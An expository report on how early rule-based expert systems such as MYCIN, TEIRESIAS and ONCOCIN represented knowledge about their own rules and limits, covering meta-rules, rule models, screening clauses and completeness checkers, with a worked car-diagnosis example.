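# Metaknowledge in expert systems: attempts to make rule-based programs recognise the limits of their competence

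## What would it mean for an expert system to know its limits?

An expert system is a program that solves problems in a narrow field by applying knowledge supplied by human specialists, mostly as if-then rules. Researchers built the early ones in university laboratories in the 1960s and 1970s, for tasks such as working out the structure of molecules or choosing antibiotics. In the 1980s companies began using them commercially. Digital Equipment Corporation, for instance, used one to check and complete customers' orders for its computers. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) explained in *Expert Systems* that the word "expert" implies narrow specialisation as well as competence, and this narrowness is often why such a program succeeds.

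When a problem goes beyond what a doctor knows, the standard practice is to refer the patient to another specialist. Most expert systems had no equivalent, and would answer a question outside their narrow field as readily as one inside it. In *Research on Expert Systems*, Buchanan (1981) listed little knowledge of their own scope and limitations among the characteristics of the programs of the day. Buchanan added that they gave hardly any guidance about whether a new problem was suitable for them.

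Metaknowledge is knowledge about knowledge. In this report, it covers whatever a program represents about its own rules, methods and limits, including meta-rules, which are rules about other rules. Saying that a program "knows" something here means that it stores the information in a form its procedures can use, and does not imply that the program is aware of it.

### Rules, interpreter and backward chaining

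Three rules for finding out why a petrol car will not start are enough to show how such a program works.

- Rule 1: IF the engine stays silent when the driver turns the key, AND the battery has charge, THEN the starter motor has failed.
- Rule 2: IF the headlamps are bright, THEN the battery has charge.
- Rule 3: IF the engine turns over without catching, AND the fuel gauge reads empty, THEN the tank is empty.

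The knowledge base consists of the rules and a list of the answers that the program accepts to each question (silent or turning over, bright or dim, empty or not empty). A separate program, the interpreter, applies the rules. It contains no information about cars and works by matching symbols, so it treats "starter motor" as a string of letters that occurs in Rule 1.

Many interpreters work by backward chaining, which means that they start from a goal and work back to the facts they need. Here the goal is to find the cause of the trouble. Rules 1 and 3 both conclude with a cause, and the interpreter begins with Rule 1. Its first condition concerns the sound of the engine. No rule concludes anything about that, so the interpreter asks the driver, who answers "silent". The next condition is that the battery has charge. Rule 2 can establish this, so the battery's charge becomes a new goal, and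 the interpreter asks about the headlamps. If the driver answers "bright", Rule 2 fires (its conditions hold, so the interpreter accepts its conclusion), then Rule 1 fires, and the program reports a failed starter motor. It never asks about the fuel gauge, because Rule 3 applies only to an engine that turns over.

The method keeps the questions short and relevant, and it limits them to facts that some rule mentions.

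MYCIN, which a Stanford University team developed in the 1970s, worked in this way on a much larger scale. It advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis, using about 450 rules and several hundred additional facts in tables. A consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions. The program chose its diagnoses from a fixed list of 120 organisms. Rules linked 25 of these to evidence, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the team's 1984 book on the project; the program could reach the others only through tables or the results of earlier cultures.

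MYCIN performed well within its field. When outside experts rated its advice and that of Stanford's own specialists on randomly selected hard cases, they disagreed with the program no more often than with the specialists. But these were the kind of cases its builders had in mind. The same chapter lists conditions that a problem should meet before anyone applies the method to it. One is that the problem fits a "closed world", with a reasonably small vocabulary that covers everything relevant. People judged whether it did when they chose the problem, and it was mostly up to the physician using the program to judge whether a particular patient belonged in that world.

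### Four cars that will not start

The coverage of a knowledge base is the set of possible cases for which it contains suitable rules. A first estimate is easy for the car system. Its three questions each have two permitted answers, so there are eight possible descriptions of a car. The rules give a cause for four of these. Two have a silent engine and bright headlamps, where the gauge reading doesn't matter, and two have an engine that turns over and an empty gauge, where the headlamps don't matter. A program could do this count on its own rules before anyone used it.

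The competence boundary separates the cases a system can be relied on to handle from the rest. It differs from the boundary around the cases where a rule fires, because a rule may fire on a case and still give a wrong answer. An example with four cars shows how much the two boundaries can differ.

If a car's engine clicks and the driver types "clicks", which is not on the list of permitted answers, the program can easily check the list and refuse the answer. MYCIN did this with bacteria that were not on its list. Medical science came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, reported that MYCIN responded to any new bacterium with "unrecognized response". The refusal is crude, but it tells the user that something is wrong. The driver may well then settle for the nearest word on the list, "silent",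 and the program will treat the car as an ordinary case.

Suppose the engine is silent and the headlamps are dim. Most drivers would suspect a flat battery, but none of the three rules covers flat batteries. Rule 2 does not fire, so Rule 1 does not fire, and the interpreter reaches the end of its rules without finding a cause. An empty result is easy to detect, so the programmer only has to make the program report it and word the report carefully, since "no rule applies" does not mean "nothing is wrong with the car".

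The next car is electric, and its main battery has run down. When the driver presses the start button, the car makes no sound, but the headlamps are bright because they run off a separate small battery. The driver therefore answers "silent" and "bright", and the program reports a failed starter motor, which the car does not have. The driver could not easily have prevented this error, because no rule mentions the type of engine and so the program does not ask about it. Similarly, physicians could answer MYCIN's questions but could not volunteer a fact it had not asked for.

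The last car does run on petrol and has nothing wrong with it. It is an automatic, and the driver has left the lever in Drive, where a safety switch stops the starter from working. The answers are again "silent" and "bright", and the program again diagnoses a faulty starter motor. Whoever wrote Rule 1 assumed, as almost anyone would, that the lever was in Park, and did not write that down.

The electric car and the automatic produce the same two answers as a car whose starter motor has failed, so a program that computes its output from those answers must give the same output for all three. Better reasoning over the same answers would not help. A measure of confidence such as MYCIN's certainty factor, a number from -1 to 1 for how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, would not help either, because it would be the same in each case. The clicking engine and the flat battery produce a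 failed match or an empty result, which the program can detect. To detect the electric car and the automatic, it needs more knowledge, including at least one more question and a reason to ask it.

It would be easy to make Rule 1 also require a petrol engine. The electric car would then fall into a gap in the rules, which the program could detect as easily as it does with the flat battery. But somebody has to think of each such condition first, and there are many. For example, an immobiliser that fails to recognise the key can also give "silent" and "bright".

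MYCIN's builders relied mainly on redundancy to protect it against gaps and errors. If several rules lead from different evidence to the same conclusion, one missing or faulty rule does little damage. Redundancy is a sensible defence against an omission like the flat battery, but it helps much less with the electric car, because every rule in the knowledge base assumes a petrol engine and additional rules by the same author would probably assume one too. *Major Lessons from This Work* similarly says that overlapping evidence can largely make up for missing data and missing rules, but that a vocabulary or set of concepts that does not suit the problem is harder to fix.

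McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research who also worked at Stanford, gave a medical counterpart to the electric car. If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die first from loss of fluid. Every word of the input was in MYCIN's vocabulary and the program had an answer to give, so no internal check failed. MYCIN also could not have worked out the danger, because, as Bobrow and colleagues pointed out, it had no model of how a disease produces symptoms or how a treatment cures. On another occasion McCarthy maliciously told the program that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, and it accepted this. Yet *Major Lessons from This Work* prints, as an example, a rule that concludes that a male patient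 is not pregnant. The rule was there to save unnecessary questions, and apparently nothing connected it with the site of a culture.

How much these failures matter depends on who is using the program. A physician, for example, would know that a cholera patient needs fluids. McCarthy asked specialists whether MYCIN should be sold to doctors, and they disagreed. Some saw no objection as long as someone kept its knowledge up to date. Others thought it nowhere near usable outside experiments because it did not recognise its own limitations. McCarthy suspected that the second opinion came partly from programmers' habit of thinking their users are idiots. The MYCIN team's own chapter gives that opinion some support, since the builders assumed a cooperative and knowledgeable user and knew of no safeguard against malice or ignorance.

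This weakness is generally called brittleness, the tendency to fail abruptly and without warning outside the competence boundary. McCarthy used "brittle" to mean both that the programs were hard to extend beyond their original scope and that they usually did not recognise their limits. These two faults suggest different remedies. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, observed that people fall back on more and more general knowledge when their specialist knowledge fails, and proposed giving programs a very large store of general facts to use in the same way. That would extend the boundary and make failure beyond it less abrupt. Metaknowledge, in the sense used here, is meant to help a program recognise its existing boundary. The two approaches overlap, since a program that had been told what an electric car is would be better able to recognise that Rule 1 does not suit one.

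### Three abilities under one name

The phrase "knowing its limits" runs together abilities that a program can have separately.

One is the system's ability to know what it knows. The car system could search the conclusions of its rules and list the causes it can diagnose, which are failed starter motors and empty tanks. With MYCIN, a physician could also ask why the program had requested a fact, and it would display the rule that needed it. This helps anyone who has to correct or trust the system, but it concerns the contents of the knowledge base, not the case at hand. Even if the owner of the electric car read all three rules on the screen, the program would still diagnose a failed starter motor.

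To recognise that a case is beyond its knowledge, an expert system must compare the case with its knowledge base. Buchanan described one such comparison in MYCIN, which told the user that it could not reach a reliable conclusion if too many facts about a patient were missing. This check detected a shortage of patient data, but in the cholera example MYCIN had enough data by its own standards and too little knowledge of the disease.

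The remaining ability is to act on the discovery. A system may warn the user by attaching a caution to its answer, abstain by giving no answer, or refer the case to a person to decide. Detecting a gap does not determine which of these the system does, or whether it does any of them. Buchanan listed six things that programs did when information was incomplete: stop, ask for it, infer it from other facts, use a default value, guess, or carry on without it. The last four all lead to an answer, and the user may see nothing unusual about it unless the designer adds a note. The car system, having found no cause for the silent engine with dim headlamps, could print "flat battery" by default because flat batteries are common. The answer would be right, but the driver could not tell that no rule supported it.

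A fair test of whether a system acts well on its limits has to count both missed errors and false alarms. A missed error is a wrong conclusion given without a warning, and a false alarm is a warning attached to a correct conclusion. If the test counted only missed errors, a system that referred every case to a person would get a perfect score despite being useless.

To refer a case, a system also needs to know who could handle it. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a section of the same 1984 lecture, McCarthy suggested that an advanced MYCIN might need to reason that a certain Dr Smith knows about cholera because Smith is a specialist in tropical medicine. The actual MYCIN could not express this kind of knowledge about another person's knowledge, because its rules could refer to bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not to doctors.

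## What did MYCIN and TEIRESIAS know about their own rules?

MYCIN's rules could not refer to doctors or, at first, to one another. Randall Davis, who worked on the project at Stanford in the 1970s, wrote a companion program, TEIRESIAS, that could analyse the rules and describe them. It was mainly meant to let a medical specialist correct and extend MYCIN's knowledge base without going through a programmer. Davis named it after the blind seer in *Oedipus the King*, who also had higher-order knowledge.

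In *Meta-Level Knowledge*, Davis and Buchanan (1977) defined knowledge about knowledge and illustrated it with four examples. Their expanded 1984 version lists what a program might store about a piece of its own knowledge, including its likely usefulness, range of applicability, running time and side effects. The electric car example in the previous section calls for a record of the range of applicability. TEIRESIAS stored four kinds of metaknowledge: function templates, schemata, rule models and meta-rules. None of them was designed to record a rule's range of applicability, although one meta-rule came close.

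Function templates are the simplest kind of metaknowledge in TEIRESIAS. Each condition in a MYCIN rule calls a small function such as SAME, which tests whether an attribute of some object has a given value (whether the infection is meningitis, for example). The template for SAME lists its arguments in order: object, attribute, value. To find which attribute a condition tests, TEIRESIAS looks up the template and reads the condition's second argument. A program can therefore inspect the rules as data as well as run them, and both the rule models and the meta-rules depend on this.

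A schema describes a type of data, such as the name of an organism, and lists what the program needs when someone adds a new one. The 1984 chapter demonstrates this with MYCIN's medical terms replaced by investment terms. An expert enters a rule that recommends shares in Georgia-Pacific. The program does not have that name, so it uses the schema to prompt the expert for where the shares trade and their risk class. When the expert enters "AMEX" as the risk class, the program rejects it because no such class exists. The program checks only the form of the answer, so it would have accepted a class that exists but was wrong for the company.

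### How a rule model finds a missing condition

A rule model is a statistical summary of the rules that reach one kind of conclusion. TEIRESIAS computed these models from the knowledge base and recomputed them whenever a relevant rule changed. Each one lists the rules it summarises, the attributes that commonly occur in their conditions and conclusions, and the attributes that tend to occur together, with a number for the strength of each pattern.

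*Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) follows one of these models through a session. MYCIN had diagnosed a bacterial infection of the blood and named two likely organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert replied that *Pseudomonas* should not be there and that two other organisms were missing. TEIRESIAS and the expert then worked back through a record of the consultation. *Pseudomonas* had come from Rule 184, which applies only if the category of the organism is not known. The expert thought MYCIN should have been able to work out the category, Enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes many gut bacteria. The existing rules about this category were correct, but a rule was missing because none of them applied to this patient.

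In the car example, a missing rule left the program with no answer about the flat battery. This gap instead led to a wrong organism in MYCIN's diagnosis, because Rule 184 treated the lack of a category as evidence. The error was not apparent until an expert read the diagnosis.

The expert then typed in a new rule: if the patient has this kind of blood infection and the culture came from a normally sterile site, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the category is Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS compared it with the model for rules of this kind, which summarised six existing rules. Those that included both the infection and the culture site usually also included the portal of entry, the place where the organism entered the body. TEIRESIAS printed a remark that the new rule lacked this condition and offered to write it. When the expert agreed, it proposed the gastrointestinal tract, which it took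 from the patient's record so that the rule would work on the current case. It also suggested adding a conclusion about the organism's identity, as most such rules have one, but the expert declined. When MYCIN ran the case again, all three errors were gone, because once it had the category, Rule 184 failed and another rule named the two missing organisms.

The suggestion was useful because, without the extra condition, the new rule would have applied with the same strength to infections that had entered the blood by any other route. A rule model can therefore help to find a missing applicability condition, the kind of fault that Rule 1 of the car system has. If other rules about starting trouble already mentioned the position of the gear lever, the program could suggest adding it to Rule 1. But a rule model only summarises existing rules, so it can't reveal a condition that all of them omit,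 such as the type of engine in the car system.

Davis recognised that the method assumes the present knowledge base is correct and a good guide to what future rules will look like. Where this is false, he wrote, the program may "continue stubbornly down the wrong path". The program also could not tell an accidental pattern from a meaningful one, which is a real worry with six rules. The session was a demonstration rather than a test. Davis had created the fault by deleting one of MYCIN's existing rules, which he chose to show off as many of TEIRESIAS's features as possible.

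### A list of weak subjects

Under the heading "Knowing what you don't know", Davis described another use for the models. TEIRESIAS ranked them by the number and strength of the rules behind each. The expert could then ask what to teach the program, and it would go through its subjects, starting with the weakest. In the printed example, the program displays that it has only two rules for concluding that an organism is enterococcus and prompts the expert for another. The expert declines, and the program moves on to infective endocarditis (an infection of the heart's lining), which also has two rules.

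This ranking comes closer than anything else in TEIRESIAS to describing where MYCIN was and was not competent. Davis called it primitive because it measured only how much the program contained on a subject, when what matters is how that compares with how much there is to know. Three or four rules may cover one subject completely, while a hundred may be too few for another. The program also could not require at least one rule for every attribute, because no rule could deduce a patient's name.

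The ranking also could not include a subject with fewer than two rules, because TEIRESIAS needed at least two to build a model. Such a ranking would have left out the many organisms on MYCIN's list that no rule linked to evidence, although the program was presumably weakest on these.

Davis saw no easy way to deduce from a knowledge base alone that it was incomplete, and was not sure what extra information would make this possible. A solution would have helped MYCIN as well as its builders. Davis cited a form of reasoning that Carbonell and Collins had described in 1973: if I know a great deal about a subject and have never heard of some important fact about it, the fact is probably false. This inference is reliable only if I do know a great deal about the subject, and counting rules does not establish that. The ranking helped the specialist who was extending the knowledge base, but MYCIN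 did not use it when diagnosing patients.

### METARULE001, step by step

Of the four kinds, only meta-rules directly affected how MYCIN handled a case. For each goal, MYCIN tried every rule that could contribute to it, which in 1978 meant at most about 50 rules. *Strategies* (1980), a draft book chapter on TEIRESIAS, argued that larger knowledge bases would make this too slow, and that a program would need advice on which rules to try first and which to skip. Meta-rules were meant to supply that advice.

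The best-known example, METARULE001, concerns infections that come back. An infection that treatment has cured only temporarily may recur as much as a month later, so an organism found earlier is a clue to the present one. According to *Strategies*, the clue is no good if the present sample is not sterile, as when it comes from a part of the body where bacteria normally live. In the words of the printed rule, slightly simplified:

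IF the culture was not obtained from a sterile source, AND there are rules whose premise mentions a previous organism that may be the same as the current one, THEN it is definite (1.0) that none of these rules is going to be useful.

The prose of the 1984 chapter describes the rule as applying to organisms from a sterile site. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the printed rule, the program code beneath it and the medical explanation in *Strategies* all give a nonsterile source.

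Suppose that MYCIN is trying to identify an organism in a sample from a patient's throat.

1. The interpreter collects all the ordinary rules that conclude something about an organism's identity. Say there are five.
2. Before trying any of them, it looks for meta-rules that belong to the same goal, and finds METARULE001.
3. It tests the first condition. MYCIN already has the source of the culture, and a throat is not sterile, so the condition holds.
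4. For the second condition, a function with the name MENTIONS goes through the five rules and uses the templates to look inside their premises for the attribute SAMEBUG, which stands for a previous organism that may be the same as this one. It finds the attribute in the second and fourth rules.
5. METARULE001 fires and gives both of these rules a utility of -1, which means "definitely not useful".
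6. The interpreter deletes every rule with a utility of -1, sorts the rest and carries on with backward chaining. It now tries only the first, third and fifth rules.

Other meta-rules changed the order of the list without shortening it. For a patient with a pelvic abscess, METARULE002 gave weak evidence (0.4) for trying the rules about Enterobacteriaceae before those about gram-positive rods, which are a less common cause. The new order seldom affected the diagnosis, because MYCIN stopped gathering evidence early only if a rule succeeded with complete certainty.

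METARULE001 selects rules by their content, not by rule number. If a specialist adds a sixth rule that refers to a previous organism, the meta-rule will cover it without anyone editing a list.

### Useful or valid?

Davis and Buchanan denied that METARULE001 identifies where some of MYCIN's knowledge stops applying, because meta-rules draw conclusions about the utility of ordinary rules, not their validity. On this view, the rules that METARULE001 removes are not wrong when the sample is unsterile, but there is little point in trying them because they would probably fail anyway, perhaps after a good deal of computation. If meta-rules did concern validity, it might make more sense to drop the meta-rules and add another condition to each of the ordinary rules they affect.

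In *Meta-Rules*, Davis (1980) defended the distinction at greater length with a medical case. A ten-year-old has sudden, sharp abdominal pain, nausea and vomiting. One possible cause is acute intermittent porphyria, a metabolic disorder that is rare in children and laborious to diagnose. A physician would look into appendicitis and other likelier causes first. A meta-rule can express this by moving the porphyria rules to the end of the list, since the patient's age is a good reason to try them later but not to think them false. If someone instead added a condition to the porphyria rules that excluded children, the program could never diagnose the disease in a child, however strong the evidence.

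This is convincing about porphyria but less so about METARULE001. The main example in Davis's 1980 paper is a meta-rule about the stock market with a certainty of 0.7, which only delays the rules it picks out. METARULE001 has a certainty of 1.0, so MYCIN deletes the rules it picks out, and they contribute nothing to the diagnosis, just as if each had contained a condition requiring a sterile source. *Strategies* also explains the deletion as a matter of validity, since the draft says that this line of reasoning is "not valid" with an unsterile sample. In practice, METARULE001 looks much like an applicability condition for a whole group of rules.

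Meta-rules could probably have expressed more conditions of that sort. For example, a meta-rule for the car system could remove every rule about starter motors if the car is electric. Without Rule 1, the program would find no cause and could report that. The meta-rule would also cover any starter-motor rule added later, which an extra condition in Rule 1 would not do. This is a reason to state some limits in meta-rules, but Davis and Buchanan did not consider it when they recommended putting conditions of validity into the rules themselves. Someone would still have to think of electric cars before writing the meta-rule.

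A meta-rule could only shorten or reorder a list of rules, and could not warn anyone. The physician normally did not notice when METARULE001 was applied, because MYCIN already had the source of the culture and did not need to ask for it. If a meta-rule did lead to a question, the user could ask to see the meta-rule, as with any other rule, but it did not show whether the remaining rules were enough for the case.

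*Strategies* comes closer to recognising a limit in its proposal for "after-the-fact" meta-rules, which would run when the program had finished working on a goal. They would test the strength of its conclusions and, if these were too weak, send it back to explore further lines of reasoning. The idea remained a proposal, and it makes sense only for a program that leaves some rules untried the first time, which MYCIN did not. The meta-rules would have caught weak conclusions, but not a confident mistake such as the one about the electric car.

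### The team's verdict

Davis had fully specified about a dozen meta-rules by the end of the work on TEIRESIAS. He admitted that they were something of "a solution looking for a problem", because MYCIN was still small enough to try every relevant rule. The team was also more concerned at the time with reaching the right diagnosis than with reaching it efficiently. Davis could not report on any system large enough to need meta-rules.

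The MYCIN team came to much the same view in *Major Lessons from This Work*. They had little experience with meta-rules and found few uses for them, because their cautious policy was to run all relevant rules. One or two meta-rules made good medical sense, but the team could get the same effect by moving their contents into the ordinary rules or by ordering the rules by hand. Looking for meta-rules at every goal took time, which was hard to justify if the program was going to run all the rules anyway. Even skipping some rules because of the patient's age, an obvious use for a meta-rule, could be done with screening clauses inside the rules themselves.

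This result applies to meta-rules as a way of saving effort. MYCIN had little need to save effort, so the result is not surprising. It does not show whether meta-rules about validity would have improved MYCIN's advice, and the team had not set out to write such rules.

They left the usefulness of meta-rules to later work, in particular to NEOMYCIN, William Clancey's reworking of MYCIN, which followed his analysis of what MYCIN's rules leave out. NEOMYCIN made the strategy of diagnosis explicit and separated it from the medical knowledge. *Major Lessons from This Work* drew two points from early experience with NEOMYCIN and similar systems. Separating the kinds of knowledge seemed to make a knowledge base easier to build, maintain and teach from. Some of a diagnostician's strategy was also hard to express in MYCIN's meta-rules, which could put rules in order but had no good way to describe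 a sequence of tasks. Both points concern how a program should conduct a diagnosis, which it may do sensibly even in a case that it should have referred to someone else.

### Where would knowledge of limits belong?

*Overview of Meta-Cognition* (Davis, 1981) sorts metaknowledge into three varieties. It is a set of notes for a book chapter, which Davis sent to two colleagues after a week of joint discussion. Its main example is the search for the source of an oil spill at a laboratory.

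Strategic metaknowledge is knowledge about which method to use and when. For instance, if oil from an unknown source has reached a stream, investigators always begin by trying to trace the flow back. MYCIN's meta-rules are this kind of metaknowledge.

Descriptive metaknowledge describes a particular rule or method, including the reasons for believing it, how certain and reliable it is, how precise its results are and what resources it takes to use. For example, chemical analysis of spilled oil takes one to several days and may not be completely reliable, because oil exposed to the weather no longer matches the standard samples.

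Systemic metaknowledge is what a system's designer knows about the problem as a whole, including the size of the search and how complete and consistent the available knowledge is. The laboratory kept 33 standard types of oil in roughly 1,000 places, so identifying the type would still leave about 30 places to check. A designer should know this before choosing a method.

The reliability and scope of a single rule would come under descriptive metaknowledge. Davis wanted programs to be able to handle remarks such as "this rule is mostly right, except under the following conditions". That describes Rule 1 in the car system fairly well, with electric cars and levers left in Drive as the exceptions. The coverage of a whole knowledge base would come under systemic metaknowledge, which Davis describes as existing in the head of the knowledge engineer, the person who builds the system. A case that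 no rule was written for is a problem of coverage, and it is harder to deal with because there is no rule to attach the remark to.

An example in the notes shows how descriptive metaknowledge can keep a rule within its proper range. Three rules recommend lime for cleaning up spills of sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid. Lime neutralises all three, and with sulphuric acid it also forms an insoluble compound that settles out of the water. Lye neutralises the acids too, but the compound it forms with sulphuric acid is soluble. If the lime runs out and the program has stored the reason for each rule, it can substitute lye in the rules for acetic and hydrochloric acid and leave the sulphuric acid rule alone. It could not distinguish the three cases from the bare rules.

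MYCIN stored reasons for some of its rules as plain text and journal references, which a physician could read but the program could not reason with. It also had numbers for certainty. In the notes, Davis names MYCIN and other programs as examples of systems that recorded justifications and certainty. He names none for reliability and accuracy, and asks the two colleagues for examples.

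## Can the limits of a system be written into its rules?

Davis wanted programs to handle the remark that a rule is mostly right except under certain conditions. The simplest way is to write the exceptions into the rule, or into the lists and questions around it. An applicability condition is a stated requirement that must hold before a rule, or the whole system, is applied to a case. "The car has a petrol engine" would be one for Rule 1 of the car system. MYCIN could check such conditions when the user typed an answer, when the interpreter tried a rule, and when a consultation began.

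### Legal answers, screening clauses and entry conditions

MYCIN had 65 attributes in 1975, and with each it stored a description of the answers it would accept. According to Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*, this could be yes or no, a number, a member of a named list such as the list of organisms, or anything at all. If a physician's answer did not fit, the program looked it up in a dictionary of synonyms, which turned "enterococcus" into "group D streptococcus", and then tried to correct the spelling. If that failed too, it printed some sample answers and repeated the question.

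This check catches the clicking engine in the car example, but it is weaker with numbers. The description of a numerical attribute required only that the answer be a number, so it did not by itself exclude a patient aged 400.

A screening clause is an early condition in a rule that can keep the program from reaching the later ones. MYCIN's interpreter tested a rule's conditions in order and dropped the rule at the first one that failed. One rule for deciding whether an organism was significant began with the site of the culture. If the site didn't meet that condition, the program didn't ask the other questions the rule would have needed. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* gives another example. Certain skin lesions suggest *Pseudomonas*, but MYCIN asked about them only if it already had other evidence for that organism, because otherwise it would seem to be asking for trivial details.

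The builders added screening clauses to spare physicians pointless questions. These clauses could also express a limit of the system's competence, but when one fails, the interpreter goes on to the next rule without telling the user.

An entry condition applies to the whole system. MYCIN's top rule, which started every consultation, looks like one. It tested whether there was an organism that required treatment, and if there was none, the physician received a message that the patient needed no therapy. However, the test relied on MYCIN's own medical rules. If these did not cover a patient's infection, the physician might have received the same message as for a patient with no infection.

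MYCIN's opening instructions to the physician included the basic condition that the case belong to its field. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* gives the wording: "It is understood that you have a patient who may have an infection."

MYCIN had a list of the infections it could treat, which in the late 1970s were bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood), meningitis and cystitis. When a user asked how to treat pneumococcal pneumonia, the program printed the list and a message that, because its knowledge base was incomplete, it would treat every other infection like bacteraemia. It then named penicillin and several other drugs. MYCIN recognised that pneumonia was outside its limits and told the user, but it still applied a default, and the physician had to decide whether the default was safe.

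### The male patient and the amniotic fluid

MYCIN's rule that a male patient is not pregnant shows how little a correct statement may do outside the task it was written for. It was an antecedent rule, so it ran as soon as the physician entered the patient's sex, without waiting for a goal that needed it. Before working through any rule's conditions, the interpreter checked whether one of them was already known to be false. If a rule's fourth condition required the patient to be pregnant and the patient was a man, the interpreter could therefore drop the rule at once. Without the antecedent rule, MYCIN might have worked through the first three conditions, asking all the questions they required, before it reached the fourth.

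MYCIN arranged its facts in a tree, with the patient at the top, the patient's cultures below and the organisms from each culture below that. Sex was an attribute of the patient, and site was an attribute of the culture. When McCarthy tricked the program by entering amniotic fluid as the site, it checked the answer against the permitted sites, which included amniotic fluid, but not against the patient's sex. MYCIN's memory then held two facts, that the patient was not pregnant and that the culture came from amniotic fluid. Recognising that these contradict each other requires knowing that amniotic fluid surrounds a fetus.

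The builders could have supplied that knowledge. MYCIN's rules could refer to several levels of the tree at once, and some rules about organisms tested the site of the culture, so a rule could have concluded from the amniotic fluid that the patient was pregnant. But that probably would not have been enough. MYCIN was designed to handle conflicting medical evidence by weighing the evidence for a conclusion against the evidence on the other side. In this case it needed to stop and ask the physician which of the two answers was wrong. That requires a constraint stating that two values may not occur together, and a procedure that checks the constraint after every answer.

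A single constraint is easy to write, but 65 attributes form 2,080 pairs, and some impossible combinations involve three or more attributes. Most of the pairs presumably need no constraint, but someone has to check them to find out. *Major Lessons from This Work* mentions that users without medical training, including one of its authors, came across similar errors through ignorance of medicine.

Builders of expert systems told a similar story, known as the "pregnant male syndrome", in which a system concludes from laboratory results that a man is pregnant because its knowledge base doesn't include the fact that only women can be. Compton, Preston and colleagues (1996) retell it in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* and suspect that it is apocryphal. In the story, the missing fact would have prevented the error, but MYCIN contained that fact and still accepted the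 culture.

### Looking for missing rules

People came up with MYCIN's conditions one at a time. A completeness checker is a program that searches for gaps by listing every combination of the conditions that the rules already mention and reporting those that no rule covers. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) described one for ONCOCIN, a later Stanford system that advised physicians on cancer patients in trials of experimental treatments.

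The checker first groups together rules that determine the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug in one drug combination. For each group, it then collects the attributes that occur in the rules' conditions, makes a table of every combination of their values and enters the rules that apply to each combination.

The paper's main example is the dose of Cytoxan, a cancer drug. Seven rules determine the dose from three attributes: whether the patient's blood counts call for a lower dose, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it is the first cycle since significant radiation treatment. Each attribute has two possible values, so there are eight combinations.

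| Blood counts call for a lower dose | Cycle of chemotherapy | First cycle since radiation | Rules that apply | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | First | Yes | 80 | No problem |
| Yes | First | Yes | 67 and 667 | Redundant |
| No | First | No | 76 (default) | No problem |
| Yes | First | No | None | Missing rule |
| No | Later | Yes | 82 | No problem |
| Yes | Later | Yes | 69 and 600 | Conflict |
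| No | Later | No | 76 (default) | No problem |
| Yes | Later | No | None | Missing rule |

Both rules missing from the group are for patients whose blood counts call for a lower dose and who have not just had radiation. For each gap, the checker writes a rule in English with the conditions filled in and the dose left blank, which the expert can supply. The conflict is at least as serious, because for the same patient Rule 69 reduces the dose on account of the blood counts and Rule 600 does not.

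Suwa and colleagues ran the checker periodically while building ONCOCIN, and it found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, though they do not report how many. Once it proposed a rule for a combination that made no medical sense, and in the discussion that followed, the team realised that several yes-or-no attributes would be better expressed as values of a single attribute. Their 1984 version, *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, adds pregnant men and alcoholic infants as examples of combinations that need no rule. A checker can leave these out of its tables only if it has the same kind of constraint that would have stopped McCarthy.

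A default rule can hide a gap. Rule 76 applies if the blood counts are normal and no other rule has succeeded, so the third and seventh lines of the table count as covered. The specialist may well have wanted that. The paper's table for the drug DTIC is more worrying. One rule cuts the dose to 25 per cent for white-cell counts from 1,500 to just under 2,000, another cuts it to 50 per cent for somewhat higher counts, and the default is 100 per cent. Neither rule covers counts below 1,500, so the default applies there, yet the checker found no problems. Some other part of ONCOCIN presumably kept such patients from getting the full dose, but the table doesn't show this.

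The checker is also limited to the attributes it finds in the rules. In the car system, it would report the gap for the flat battery but not the one for the electric car, because its table would have no column for engine type.

### Three and a half billion combinations

The table for Cytoxan is small because it has only three attributes with two values each. Twenty attributes with three values each would give 3²⁰, or 3,486,784,401, combinations. A specialist who judged one every second, day and night, would need about 110 years to judge them all.

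Compton and colleagues considered completeness checks "not very useful" in practice, partly because of the time needed and partly because most of the possible combinations of attribute values may never occur. One of their data sets contained 21,822 thyroid test cases, each described by 32 attributes. Even if every attribute had only two values, there would be more than four billion possible combinations, and the data set could contain at most one in about 200,000 of them. The group had also found that experts start to speculate when asked about combinations outside their experience. Compton and colleagues preferred to let a system warn its users when a case differed from earlier ones.

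The point about speculation is more damaging. A program can detect and report a combination that has no rule. Once an expert fills that gap with a guess, the program gives an answer like any other, and the knowledge base looks more complete. A checker that presses experts to fill every gap could therefore make a system less likely to recognise its limits.

Both objections are weaker when the checker is applied to small groups of related rules, as Suwa and colleagues did. If 20 attributes with three values each fall into five separate groups of four, each group has 81 combinations and the whole system has 405, which a specialist can read through. ONCOCIN's subject also helped. The written plans for the trials specified when and how to change a treatment, so the specialist could presumably look up the answer for many of the gaps.

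Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues also applied the method outside ONCOCIN. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (1987) describes CHECK, a program that looked for missing rules and other faults, which they had used on a wide variety of knowledge bases. They reported that it helped to find gaps that both the expert and the knowledge engineer had overlooked.

Checking each small group separately misses combinations that span groups. If the patient's sex appears in one table and the site of the culture in another, no line will contain both. The division also suited ONCOCIN better than it would have suited MYCIN, because every value in ONCOCIN was certain and so a patient matched exactly one line of a table. MYCIN could hold several values for an attribute, each with its own certainty factor, so a patient might match several lines.

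### Findings that the diagnosis does not explain

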